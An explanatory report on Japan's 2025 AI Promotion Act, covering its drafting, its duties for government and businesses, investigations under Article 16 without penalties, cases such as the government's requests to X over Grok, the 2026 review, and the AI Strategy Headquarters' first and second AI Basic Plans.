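# Japan's AI Promotion Act, the AI Strategy Headquarters and the AI Basic Plan

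## What the Act is and the duties it sets

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law specifically on artificial intelligence. Its full title describes it as a law for promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. Most of its 28 articles set tasks for the national government: supporting research, training people, issuing guidelines, drawing up a national plan and running a headquarters under the Prime Minister. One article places duties on businesses, and the Act contains no penalties. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add binding duties and penalties, but it had not become law as of early December.

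### From guidelines to a statute

Before 2025, Japan dealt with AI through guidelines and laws written for other purposes. The Penal Code's offences of defamation, malware and fraud already covered real incidents: a sexual video with a celebrity's face swapped in, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a swindler's use of generative AI to invent a female character. Such offences are hard law, meaning legal duties backed by sanctions. Ministries also issued soft law, meaning guidance that relies on voluntary compliance. The privacy regulator warned users of generative AI about personal data in June 2023, the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in March 2024 how copyright law applies to AI training, and two ministries published general guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024.

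The government set up an expert panel, the AI Strategy Council, in May 2023. A study group under the council began work on 2 August 2024, according to the timeline in Fukuoka (2025), *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter by a lawyer who sat in the group. Its tasks included considering whether Japan needed AI legislation. In their interim report of 4 February 2025, *中間とりまとめ* (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, 2025), the council and the study group concluded that it did.

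Their two reasons were that Japan used little AI and that its people did not trust it. Only 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, the share was 46.8%, compared with 84.7% in the United States. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, an outline of the bill, added that private AI investment in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. On trust, both documents relied on a KPMG survey of 17 countries. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in the survey, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The outline compared that 77% with lower figures from the United States, Germany and China, but Japan was in the middle of the 17 countries.

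Officials linked the two reasons by arguing that worry keeps people from using AI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), a January briefing for the bureau that vets government bills, cites a 2024 opinion poll. About 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, and about 70% of those who had not used it felt more worry. These results fit the officials' argument, but they would look the same if hopeful people were more likely to try AI.

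The experts decided against proposing penalties. In the interim report, they acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought that drawing clear boundaries would take time and that the rules might stifle the field. They added that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them hold back products unnecessarily. They therefore wanted legal regulation only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. They also argued that a law without penalties can discipline companies to some degree just by stating their duties, but gave no example.

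The public was less sure about relying on voluntary compliance. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) records 4,557 comments from four weeks of consultation, 4,217 of them from 1,868 individuals. Many individuals asked for penalties and for compulsory disclosure of training data. Companies mostly asked for precise definitions and for investigations that would not expose trade secrets or take up too much staff time. The electronics industry association JEITA objected that the case for voluntary compliance rested on the habits of Japanese firms, although foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. SoftBank warned that some foreign firms might weigh the risk of a penalty against the profit and move into grey areas. The secretariat responded to the calls for penalties by pointing to the criminal law, and it added training-data transparency to the topics for a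 future guideline. The report kept its preference for voluntary compliance.

The cabinet approved the bill and sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025. On 24 April the lower house's Cabinet Committee attached to the bill a list of requests for the government. In this list, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), the committee asked for measures including strict action against deepfake pornography and research on AI alignment, which it described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The upper house passed the bill on 28 May with the votes of the Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito and three other parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party, according to The Japan News's *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The Act was promulgated on 4 June, and its general provisions and basic measures took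 effect that day. The chapters on the plan and the headquarters took effect on 1 September 2025, and the law has been fully in force since then, according to the Cabinet Office's web page on the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

### A basic law in four chapters

In Japan, a basic law sets principles, duties and planning arrangements for a policy field and leaves detailed rules to other statutes. The AI Promotion Act is a law of this kind, although its title does not include the words "basic law" and its drafters called it a "law of principles". *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, classes it as a "fundamental law", another translation of the Japanese term for "basic law".

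Japan already had two basic laws that touched on AI, but Cabinet Office officials said in their briefing that these were not enough. The Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation deals with research, and the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society deals with the use of information technology. AI moves from laboratory to market so fast that the officials wanted one policy for the whole process. Neither law had a principle on national security either. The officials took as their model a 2014 statute on health and medical strategy, which also covers everything from research to practical use.

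Chapter I (Articles 1 to 10) contains the purpose, the definition, the principles and the duties of each group in society. Chapter II (Articles 11 to 17) lists the government's tasks. Chapter III is a single article on the AI Basic Plan, and Chapter IV (Articles 19 to 28) sets up the AI Strategy Headquarters. A supplementary provision directs the government to review how the Act is working and to take further measures if it finds them necessary. The drafters said these measures could include new legislation if risks not yet visible in 2025 appear.

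Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" in two parts (Japanese and English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, 2025). The first is technology needed to substitute, by artificial means, for the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement. The second is technology for information systems that use the first kind to process an input and produce an output. The drafters placed machine learning and natural language processing in the first part. In the second they placed chips that speed up training, tools for cleaning training data, and digital watermarks that mark content as machine-made. They mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, and chose "inference" over "prediction", the term in the law on self-driving vehicles, because general-purpose systems do more than predict.

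The definition is very broad, with no threshold for computing power, no list of dangerous uses and no exemption for small systems. As long as the Act forbids nothing, this breadth places little burden on companies, and it lets the government support chip research and watermarking under the same law as chatbots.

Article 3 sets the principles. Its first paragraph ties AI policy to the two older basic laws, and the remaining four are new:

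- Japan is to keep its own capacity for AI research and make its AI industry more competitive, since the technology matters to the economy and to national security.
- Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- The state must take measures against misuse, including measures for transparency.
- Japan is to develop AI in cooperation with other countries and to endeavour to lead that cooperation.

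The misuse principle, in Article 3(4), lists three harms: use for crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. It distinguishes wrongful purposes from improper methods, in both research and use, and the Cabinet Office officials gave an example of each combination. In research, a developer who trains a model on virus-writing data so that amateurs can make malware has a wrongful purpose. A developer who knowingly trains on a pirate site, and takes no steps to stop the model from imitating existing works, uses an improper method. In use, someone who clones a voice for fraud has a wrongful purpose, and an employee who types customers' data into a service without knowing who will receive it uses an improper method.

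None of this makes the four acts illegal under the AI Promotion Act. The Copyright Act still governs whether training on pirated works infringes copyright. Article 3(4) requires that transparency measures "must be implemented" but does not specify by whom, so it does not oblige any developer to provide them. Article 4 gives that responsibility to the state.

### Who owes what

The Act gives each group its own duties, some worded more strongly than others. The weakest is the duty to endeavour, which legally requires a group to make an effort but carries no sanction for failing to do so.

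| Actor | Own activity | Cooperation with public measures |
|---|---|---|
| National government (Art. 4) | "is responsible for" making and carrying out AI policy; "is to promote" AI in its own offices | none stated |
| Local governments (Art. 5) | "responsible for" measures suited to their area | share roles with the national government |
| Research institutes (Art. 6) | endeavour to do research, spread results and train people | endeavour to cooperate |
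| Businesses (Art. 7) | endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI | **must cooperate** |
| Citizens (Art. 8) | endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI | endeavour to cooperate |

The state has the broadest responsibility. It is also to strengthen coordination among public bodies, research institutes and businesses under Article 9, and to take the legislative and financial measures its policy needs under Article 10. Chapter II sets out more specific tasks. Under Article 11, the government is to promote research from basic science to practical application and help institutes pass on their results. The drafters saw a special need for public money in basic research because large American companies hold so much of it and keep it secret. Article 12 covers supercomputers, data centres and datasets to be shared with research institutes and businesses that could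 not afford their own. One example in the briefing is the government's stock of good Japanese-language data, which could help models write more natural Japanese.

Article 14 covers specialists, for whom the officials envisaged online courses, skill standards and recognised training programmes. Article 15 covers the general public, for whom they envisaged checklists, model curricula and training for teachers. Under Article 17 the government is to promote international cooperation and take an active part in writing international norms, as it did in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework on advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023. Articles 13 (guidelines) and 16 (investigation with guidance) affect companies more directly. All these articles use the wording that the government "is to" act, but they set no budget, deadline or target that anyone could use to show it had failed.

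*日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026) describes Article 7 as in substance the only provision addressed to companies. The first half of the article only asks companies to make an effort to use more AI, which is unusual for regulation. The second half ends in *shinakereba naranai* ("must"), the usual Japanese wording for an obligation, whereas the articles on research institutes and citizens use *tsutomeru* ("make an effort").

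Commentators have not always distinguished a duty to cooperate from a duty to endeavour to cooperate. The Future of Privacy Forum, working from a machine translation, describes the business duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate". Neither the enacted text nor the official English summary supports that reading. In the summary, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, businesses "shall cooperate". The drafters chose the verb deliberately. In the January briefing, Cabinet Office officials explained that the Act should expressly ask for companies' cooperation because companies link research to society, and the draft attached to that briefing already had "must cooperate". Between January and enactment, the drafters softened Japan's promise to play a leading role in international cooperation to a promise to endeavour to do so, but they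 left the business duty unchanged.

A company that "must" cooperate breaks the law if it refuses, unlike a citizen, but the Act gives no authority the power to fine the company or order it to comply. The duty also depends on the measures that the national and local governments adopt under Articles 4 and 5, so a company has nothing to do until an authority has adopted a measure and asks for its cooperation.

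The experts' interim report called for a legal basis for the government to request information from domestic and foreign companies, both in general surveys of AI use and after serious incidents, because such inquiries would fail without the companies' help. It also recommended that these requests respect due process and privacy and not be used arbitrarily, but Article 7, which sets out the duty to cooperate, doesn't include those limits.

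It is less clear whether a company must also follow the government's guidelines in order to "cooperate". Guidelines are a public measure, so the wording could cover them. But the drafters described the guidelines they had in mind as having no compulsory force, and it would be strange if Article 7 made them binding indirectly. The more natural reading is that a company must deal with the authorities in good faith, answering questions and taking part in inquiries, but may depart from a guideline. In practice, the pressure comes from the guidance the government can give under Article 16 and from the company's concern for its reputation. That may be enough for a large Japanese firm, but JEITA's objection applies fully to a firm with little reputation or business in Japan to lose.

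### Three businesses under Article 7

Article 7 applies to "utilization business operators", meaning anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, and anyone else who intends to use AI in business. The drafters deliberately chose "intends" because they saw no reason to separate companies that already use AI from those about to start.

A shop that answers its customers with a chatbot is a utilization business operator under Article 7, even if it did not build the chatbot and does not pay for it. The Act has no exemption for small firms. The shop must try to use AI actively in its business, and it must cooperate if the government surveys retailers about their use of AI. Article 7 does not cover a shop with no plans to use AI or a customer who chats with the bot. The customer has only the weaker duty that applies to citizens.

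A foreign company that offers its model to Japanese users as a paid service also fits the description, since it provides a service that uses AI. But it is unclear whether the Act applies to companies abroad, because the enacted text has no clause that includes or excludes them. In their interim report, the experts had argued that excluding foreign companies would disadvantage domestic rivals, and urged the government to consider rules that clearly covered foreign operators. During the consultation, JEITA proposed a provision like the one on foreign businesses in the personal information law.

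Officials' statements in the Diet help clarify whether the Act applies to foreign entities. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal summary by the lawyer Akira Komatsu, the parliamentary discussions made clear that it is expected to. This is good evidence of how the government will read Article 7, and it fits the wording, which does not distinguish by nationality. But it remains an expectation, because the text does not mention the point. The uncertainty hardly matters for a foreign provider with a Tokyo office, because the authorities can address their requests to the office, as the experts suggested. The lower house's committee noted that foreign services make up most of the generative AI used in Japan, so much of the Act's practical reach depends on whether it covers foreign entities.

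The Act is hardest to apply to a developer abroad that publishes open weights, the trained parameters of a model that anyone can download and run, and has no office, staff or customers in Japan. It is unclear whether such a developer meets either half of the definition. In the Japanese text, developing or providing AI products is an example of using AI "in business activities", and the Cabinet Office officials summarised the term in the same way. A company that releases weights to win users for its paid services probably meets that test, but a university or a group of volunteers probably does not and would look more like a research institute, which need only endeavour to cooperate. Even for the company, it is uncertain whether downloads by people in Japan from a foreign server amount to business with a link to Japan. Chambers advises foreign entities to take the Act into account if they intend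 to do AI-related business in Japan, but this developer may not intend to.

If the government concludes that Article 7 applies, it could ask the developer to cooperate, but the developer could ignore the request. The developer has no Japanese branch to contact, and the government has no penalty to impose. The authorities would have more success with a Japanese company that downloads the weights and builds a service on them, because that company is itself a utilization business operator, though it may know little about how the model was trained.

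## Investigation, guidance and naming without penalties

Article 16 is the Act's main tool for dealing with companies whose AI harms people. The government can look into a case and then give the company guidance or advice, but the Act gives it no power to issue orders, conduct inspections or impose fines. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under the article.

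### How an inquiry under Article 16 works

In Japanese Law Translation's bilingual text, Article 16 sets the government a sequence of tasks:

1. Collect information on trends in AI research, development and use in Japan and abroad.
2. Analyse cases in which someone developed or used AI for a wrongful purpose or by an improper method and infringed people's rights or interests.
3. Consider countermeasures based on that analysis.
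4. Give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures", based on the results.

In their January 2025 briefing, Cabinet Office officials said they would collect information mainly through questionnaires to public bodies and businesses, and would investigate individual cases after a crime, a data leak or a copyright infringement involving AI. The last step included public warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, new policies to promote AI and a review of existing rules. The officials said the whole article was meant to help a wide range of people understand AI, so that they develop and use it properly, which is closer to the purpose of a research programme than to that of a regulator.

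Suppose fraudsters use a voice-cloning app to impersonate their victims' relatives. The government could ask the app's provider how it checks that speakers have consented, work out how the fraud succeeded, advise the provider to add a safeguard and warn the public. If the provider refused to answer, it would breach its duty to cooperate under Article 7, but the Act attaches no consequence to this and does not let officials enter its offices or examine its records. If the provider ignored the advice, officials could not fine it or order it to change the app under the Act. The police could still pursue the fraudsters under the Penal Code.

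The second task covers only infringements that have already occurred, so it excludes a model that could help someone attack a power grid but has not yet harmed anyone. The government can still study such a model under Article 16, which also covers trends and any other research that helps promote AI, but it has no stronger means of getting answers from the developer.

Article 25 separately lets the AI Strategy Headquarters, the body of ministers that coordinates AI policy, request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. The officials' examples included the research institute RIKEN and public universities. When it sees a special need, the Headquarters may also ask anyone else for cooperation. The Japanese text uses *motomeru* ("request" or "require") for public bodies and the softer *irai suru* ("ask") for everyone else. The officials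 expected to use the second provision mainly for hearings with outside experts, and it would be a poor basis for investigating an unwilling company.

The Act also sets no limits on what officials may ask of companies, although the government's expert panel had wanted some. The upper house's Cabinet Committee tried to address this on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, with a resolution asking the government to protect trade secrets during inquiries and avoid demanding excessive disclosure or effort. The resolution, which the Cabinet Office publishes alongside the Act, also asked officials to gather information quickly from companies and users after an incident, and to share information in normal times so that they could detect accidents early. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

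### Whether the government may name companies

The Future of Privacy Forum, citing reports in the Japanese press, describes a "name and shame" mechanism in the Act, under which the government could publicly identify companies that do not comply. One of these reports, Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz*, published on 20 January 2025, cites unnamed officials on the bill that the Cabinet Office was then preparing. Under the bill, the government would investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not deal with, give the company guidance or advice and then be able to publish its name. It would also alert the public to keep users safe. The officials mentioned AI that might assist cyberattacks or fraud, or encourage discrimination. They ruled out penalties and improvement orders.

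Article 16 has no clause on publishing names. The draft attached to the January briefing matches the enacted article word for word, so it gives no sign that the Diet removed such a clause. In the briefing, the officials explained what the last step would cover and did not include naming.

Any such power must therefore come from the general words at the end of the article, under which the government may provide information to "other people" as well as to companies, and may take "other necessary measures". A public warning about a dangerous service would hardly help users if it could not identify the service, so naming a service for safety reasons fits the text reasonably well.

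Article 16 is much less suited to naming a company as punishment. Measures under the article must be based on the results of an investigation, and a company that merely leaves a questionnaire unanswered has not necessarily harmed anyone. A participant in the government's 2026 review of the Act also said that the article is not meant as a sanction.

The upper house resolution also suggests that committee members did not regard publishing names as a settled power. The committee asked the government to work out effective measures for foreign companies and for businesses that ignore guidance, and to take whatever steps proved necessary, but it did not mention naming. Its members would have had less reason to make this request if they had thought the power was settled. A careful company should assume that the government could name it in a safety warning, but it would have good grounds to object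 if officials published its name only because it had refused to cooperate.

### The Article 13 guideline

Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines that reflect the intent of international norms. The drafters had in mind the guiding principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, as well as any norms that countries might later agree on. They noted that these norms do not require governments to compel anyone, and concluded that a non-binding guideline was enough. The Headquarters adopted the guideline on 19 December 2025. Its formal title refers to ensuring appropriate AI research, development and use.

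The Cabinet Office's draft outline of the guideline listed ten principles: human-centredness, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. It also called for precautions in proportion to risk, involvement of the people affected, governance throughout a system's life, and quick revision as the technology changes.

Under the draft, developers, other businesses and research institutes have the same tasks. They are to set up internal governance of AI, make their systems sufficiently safe, and be transparent enough for the people they deal with to trust them. They are also to plan for business continuity and show consideration for those with a stake in the data AI depends on. Citizens are to use AI responsibly, and public bodies are to lead by example and account for their own use.

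These tasks are broad. The draft outline does not specify how safe is "sufficient" or what a developer must publish about its training data, so two companies could disclose very different amounts and both reasonably believe they had followed it. The guideline may still affect an investigation, because Article 16 does not define "inappropriate methods" and officials who have to judge a company's conduct will find the guideline a convenient standard.

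The Cabinet Office planned to connect the guideline to Article 16 through AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-affiliated body that evaluates AI models. AISI had been supplying evaluation tools for others to use. Under the plan, it would itself test models against the guideline and the older guidelines for AI businesses, and its tests would cover more than safety. The government would use the results in its Article 16 investigations and revise the guidelines based on what it learned. This could make the general principles more precise over time, but it depends on access to the models, which the Act does not require developers to give AISI.

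A voluntary guideline also works better if the companies expected to follow it have had a say in it. In June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained to the Cabinet Office that less than a week was too short for a consultation on the government's AI plan. It said it had made a similar complaint about the guideline's process, and asked for future consultations to last about a month.

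### The requests to X and OpenAI

The best-known test came in January 2026. Users of the social media platform X had been using Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter pictures of real people, often to sexualise them. According to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and that the company had not yet replied. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reported that officials had also sent written questions about how X prevented violations of privacy and of people's rights in their own likeness.

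The government wanted X to report its plan for dealing with the problem. If nothing improved, the government might issue guidance under the Act, according to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026). Onoda said the government would consider all options, including legal measures.

The government thus presented guidance under the Act as a possible next step. Its questions fit the fact-finding part of Article 16, since people had already suffered harm. But a ministry can question a company without statutory power, so the request alone does not show that the government had opened a formal Article 16 investigation. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok, which the AI Promotion Act does not authorize Japan's government to do.

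In October 2025 the Cabinet Office had made a similar request to OpenAI, asking it to avoid copyright infringement after users of its video generator Sora 2 made clips with characters from Japanese anime.

The clearest evidence on how companies respond comes from the working group that the Cabinet Office set up in October 2026 to review the Act. The group wrote in its draft outline of 18 November that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. It did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, or give the number of refusals, so the outline does not show whether X was among the businesses that did not cooperate or whether refusal was common.

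Members had already discussed the problem at their first meeting on 28 October. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises the minutes, which do not attribute remarks to individuals. One opinion was that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. A member also raised Article 16's focus on harm that has already happened, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of harm.

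### The case for relying on voluntary compliance

Supporters of a law without penalties argued that existing laws covered the harms, that companies would cooperate to protect their reputations, and that sanctions would discourage investment. Experience since 2025 provides evidence on each claim.

Existing law covers much of what people do with AI, and the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill described the Act as an addition to it. The lower house's Cabinet Committee also relied on existing laws to deal with deepfake pornography. In its resolution, which the Cabinet Office publishes with the Act, the committee asked the government to press website operators harder to delete illegal material.

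The claim is weaker for companies that supply AI to others. In the Grok case, the law may apply to a user who posts a degrading image, but the government wanted X to change the tool that made such images easy to produce. In the 2026 review, members pointed out that industry laws apply close to the point of use and do not regulate how models are developed and tested. The secretariat also noted that these laws had no provisions for companies that offer AI as a service.

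The working group still wants existing laws and guidelines to handle most AI risks, but it proposes an exception for unknown risks and for harm on an unprecedented scale, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Punishing the attacker after such a disaster would do little good, and Article 16's case analysis would also start too late.

Research on how Japan is governed gives some support to the claim about reputation. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi M. Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, who point to Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, in which ministries steer companies through recommendations that have no legal force. Voluntary guidelines can constrain companies in practice because companies care about compliance and reputation, and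 ministries work closely with organised business.

This mechanism depends on a continuing relationship with the ministries, which a foreign provider may lack, and on somebody noticing a refusal. The working group has reported refusals without naming the companies, so refusing has so far done little harm to their reputations. If the government wants reputational harm to serve as a penalty, it needs a clearer basis for naming companies, or at least to start naming them regularly.

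The refusals show that voluntary cooperation is incomplete, but the refusal rate can't be calculated without the number of companies approached. The refusals may matter more than their number suggests, because companies with something to hide have the strongest reason not to answer. Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with severe effects. A company can cooperate in many minor cases and still withhold a test result that would have revealed a serious danger.

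At the working group's hearing on 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said developers' own efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced models. It also asked for a system in which several countries would accept the same evaluation and report. Its support is significant because the rules would apply to it, but a large developer that already has to report elsewhere would find them easier to meet than a new competitor would.

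The claim about investment is the hardest to test. Japan's private AI investment was low in 2023, when the country had no AI-specific law and so no AI-specific penalties. According to the Cabinet Office's bill summary, China, whose government steers AI through central directives, attracted about $7.8 billion that year, roughly eleven times as much as Japan. The comparison shows that light regulation had not been enough to bring investment to Japan. It doesn't prove that penalties are harmless, because the two countries differ in market size and many other ways.

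Developments since the Act passed do not settle the matter either. Wang and Yokoyama found that personal use of generative AI rose sharply and that the share of companies trying it approached international levels, but the gap in deployment between large and small firms did not narrow. They attribute the persistent gap to smaller firms' lack of capital, technical staff and managerial authority. Leaving fines out of a law cannot provide any of these. The figures also measure use rather than investment, and nobody knows what they would have been under a law with penalties.

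The companies at the November hearing were more concerned with the design of new rules. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted any reporting duty to cover only incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan, which would leave out dangers that some working group members want reported early. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to limit what companies must report and to protect trade secrets. It also worried that the burden would fall on domestic companies if the rules did not reach foreign ones. Some working group members shared that concern, and one warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

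These objections are a good reason to keep any duties narrow and clear, but a weaker one for letting a company ignore questions after its product has hurt someone. A cooperative company does the same work to answer whether or not there is a penalty for silence, so a penalty limited to refusals would mainly affect companies that do not cooperate under Article 16 as it stands.

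## The AI Strategy Headquarters and the AI Basic Plan

The Act gives officials little power over companies but gives the cabinet a way to steer its own ministries. The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of all the ministers, drafts a national AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to adopt. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025 and a second in July 2026.

### A headquarters of ministers

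Article 19 sets up the Headquarters within the cabinet. Under Article 20, it drafts the AI Basic Plan and promotes its implementation, and designs and coordinates other important AI measures. The Prime Minister chairs it under Article 22. Article 23 makes the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the Minister for AI Strategy deputy chairs, and Article 24 makes every other minister a member. Article 26 assigns the administrative work to the Cabinet Office. Under Article 27, the Prime Minister is also the minister legally responsible for the Headquarters, and Article 28 lets the cabinet settle any remaining details by order.

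Ministries keep the powers they had before the Act. The Headquarters is not a regulator, so it does not license AI systems or inspect companies. A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays still deals with the health authorities, but the Headquarters might step in if two ministries were writing overlapping rules for that software. According to a Cabinet Office paper from April 2026, experts suggested early that year that avoiding such double regulation be one of its roles.

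The Headquarters has the same members as the cabinet, so its formal meetings mostly confirm what officials have already agreed. The meeting that approved the first plan and the Article 13 guideline lasted ten minutes, according to the Cabinet Office minutes, and ministers changed neither text.

At its first meeting, on 12 September 2025, the Headquarters set up two bodies to do the preparatory work: a council of officials from the ministries concerned and the Expert Panel on AI Strategy. The panel first met a week later under Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. The Cabinet Office minutes list sixteen members at that meeting, including academics, lawyers, the head of AISI and executives from Sony, NEC and the AI developer Sakana AI. None came from a trade union or a consumer group, although the plan deals with employment and harm to users.

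In early 2026, five working groups met to prepare the second plan. Four covered industrial structure, legal and social frameworks, training, and human capabilities respectively, and the fifth covered both data and AISI.

### From outline to cabinet decision

Under Article 18, the plan must set out the government's basic policy on AI, the measures it should take and whatever else it needs to carry them out. The Headquarters prepares a draft, and the Prime Minister asks the cabinet to adopt it and then publishes the adopted plan without delay. Changes to the plan follow the same procedure. The article does not require a public consultation or a vote in the Diet, and it sets no deadline.

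The first plan took just over three months to prepare. The expert panel received a rough outline at its first meeting, and the Headquarters considered a fuller one at its own second meeting. The government then consulted the public on outlines of the plan and the guideline from 21 to 27 November. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of the panel's meeting on 5 December, it received 603 comments on the plan, most of them about how to promote innovation while dealing with risk. Two panel members, Akiko Murakami of AISI and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, read the comments as a sign of strong public concern about safety.

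The panel discussed full drafts on 5 December and left the final wording to Matsuo. That day, the secretariat opened a second consultation on the guideline because it affected businesses and citizens widely. It announced no consultation on the full text of the plan. The Headquarters approved the plan on 19 December and the cabinet adopted it on 23 December, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* reported.

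The adopted plan includes a staffing goal for AISI and a promise to measure progress against benchmarks, both added late in the drafting. An earlier draft published by the Cabinet Office had neither, but it proposed guidelines on paying the owners of creative content. The adopted plan replaces those guidelines with general promises to promote payment and to provide advice on infringement.

### The first plan and its numbers

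The government organised the plan around four policies, according to the Cabinet Office's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2025), a provisional English translation:

- "Adopt AI" covers use in government, subsidies for small firms and data sharing between organisations.
- "Create AI" covers research, chips, data centres, Japanese-language data and robots.
- "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" covers the Article 13 guideline, Article 16 investigations, AISI and international rules.
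- "Collaborate with AI" covers jobs, education, legal liability and intellectual property.

The first two policies depend on each other. The government wants people to use AI first, so that their use produces data and reveals problems for Japanese developers to solve. This responds to the low usage that led to the Act. But if people mainly use foreign services, much of the data and revenue may go to foreign companies, so this cycle depends heavily on organisations in Japan sharing what they learn.

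Press reports before the cabinet decision gave more ambitious numbers than the plan contains. On 6 December, Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* described a draft with goals for public use and private investment. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025) later reported a separate figure for public spending that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government had announced at the Headquarters meeting of 19 December.

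| Reported figure | Where it came from | In the adopted plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the public using AI, and eventually 80% | Draft seen by Jiji Press | No |
| About ¥1 trillion of private investment | Draft seen by Jiji Press | No |
| Over ¥1 trillion of government investment | Headquarters meeting, 19 December | No |
| About twice as many AISI staff | Later draft of the plan | Yes |

The expert panel's doubts probably explain why the usage and investment goals disappeared. On 5 December, the day Jiji Press obtained its draft, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka told the panel that numbers without a sound basis would damage trust in the policy, and that there was no need to force them in yet. Matsuo also wanted to avoid setting targets hastily. Miho Naganuma of NEC, however, thought numerical targets would make the policy more effective.

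Several members also worried about what a usage rate measures. Someone who tries a chatbot once counts as a user, and so does a company that buys AI software and gains nothing from it. Murakami wanted the government to also track results such as lighter workloads, and Ren Ito of Sakana AI wanted it to look for cases where AI had changed how a business works.

The adopted plan keeps the goal of doubling AISI's staff, which Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported on 12 December. It commits the government to doing this "immediately" and uses as a benchmark Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 staff and had an initial budget of £100 million. The plan gives no headcount for AISI itself, so readers cannot tell from it how far doubling would close the gap.

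Murakami told the panel that AISI had too few people and too little money compared with its foreign counterparts. She also warned that it would have to cope with rapid growth and needed a clearer mission. Ito agreed that AISI should do more than safety work, but cautioned against handing it every task.

### Why a second plan came so soon

The government had expected to revise the plan about once a year. But on 19 December, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan, Takaichi told ministers to expand it by the following summer. She wanted a roadmap for public and private investment, with investment targets, legal reforms, training and a data strategy. The working groups met in February and March 2026, the government presented a draft on 19 June, and the cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July.

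The Japan Association of New Economy had less than a week to comment on the June draft. In its submission to the Cabinet Office, the group accepted that the government had no obligation to consult, but argued that a plan to transform the whole of society through AI needed industry's cooperation. The complaint is fair, and the consultation on the first plan had lasted only seven days. Short deadlines also favour companies that already have a seat on the expert panel.

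The second plan keeps the four policies but adds a principle of "trial, learning and iteration". Officials and companies are to try things first and improve them later, without assuming they must get everything right. One member of the working groups had supported this approach but wanted more caution where AI could endanger life, health or human rights. The new principle has no such exception, although another principle requires the government to reduce risks while it promotes innovation.

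#### Agents, specialised systems and robots

AI agents, which plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct their own work, appear in both plans but are central to the second. According to the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026), the situation had changed significantly in only six months, and agents were starting to run whole operations in business and government.

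The government also chose two areas where it thinks Japan can compete. "Vertical AI" combines specialised data, models and applications in a system for one field, such as medicine or shipbuilding. "Physical AI" controls machines such as robots and self-driving vehicles. A shipyard might use vertical AI to record how its experienced workers solve problems, and later use physical AI so that robots can apply that knowledge.

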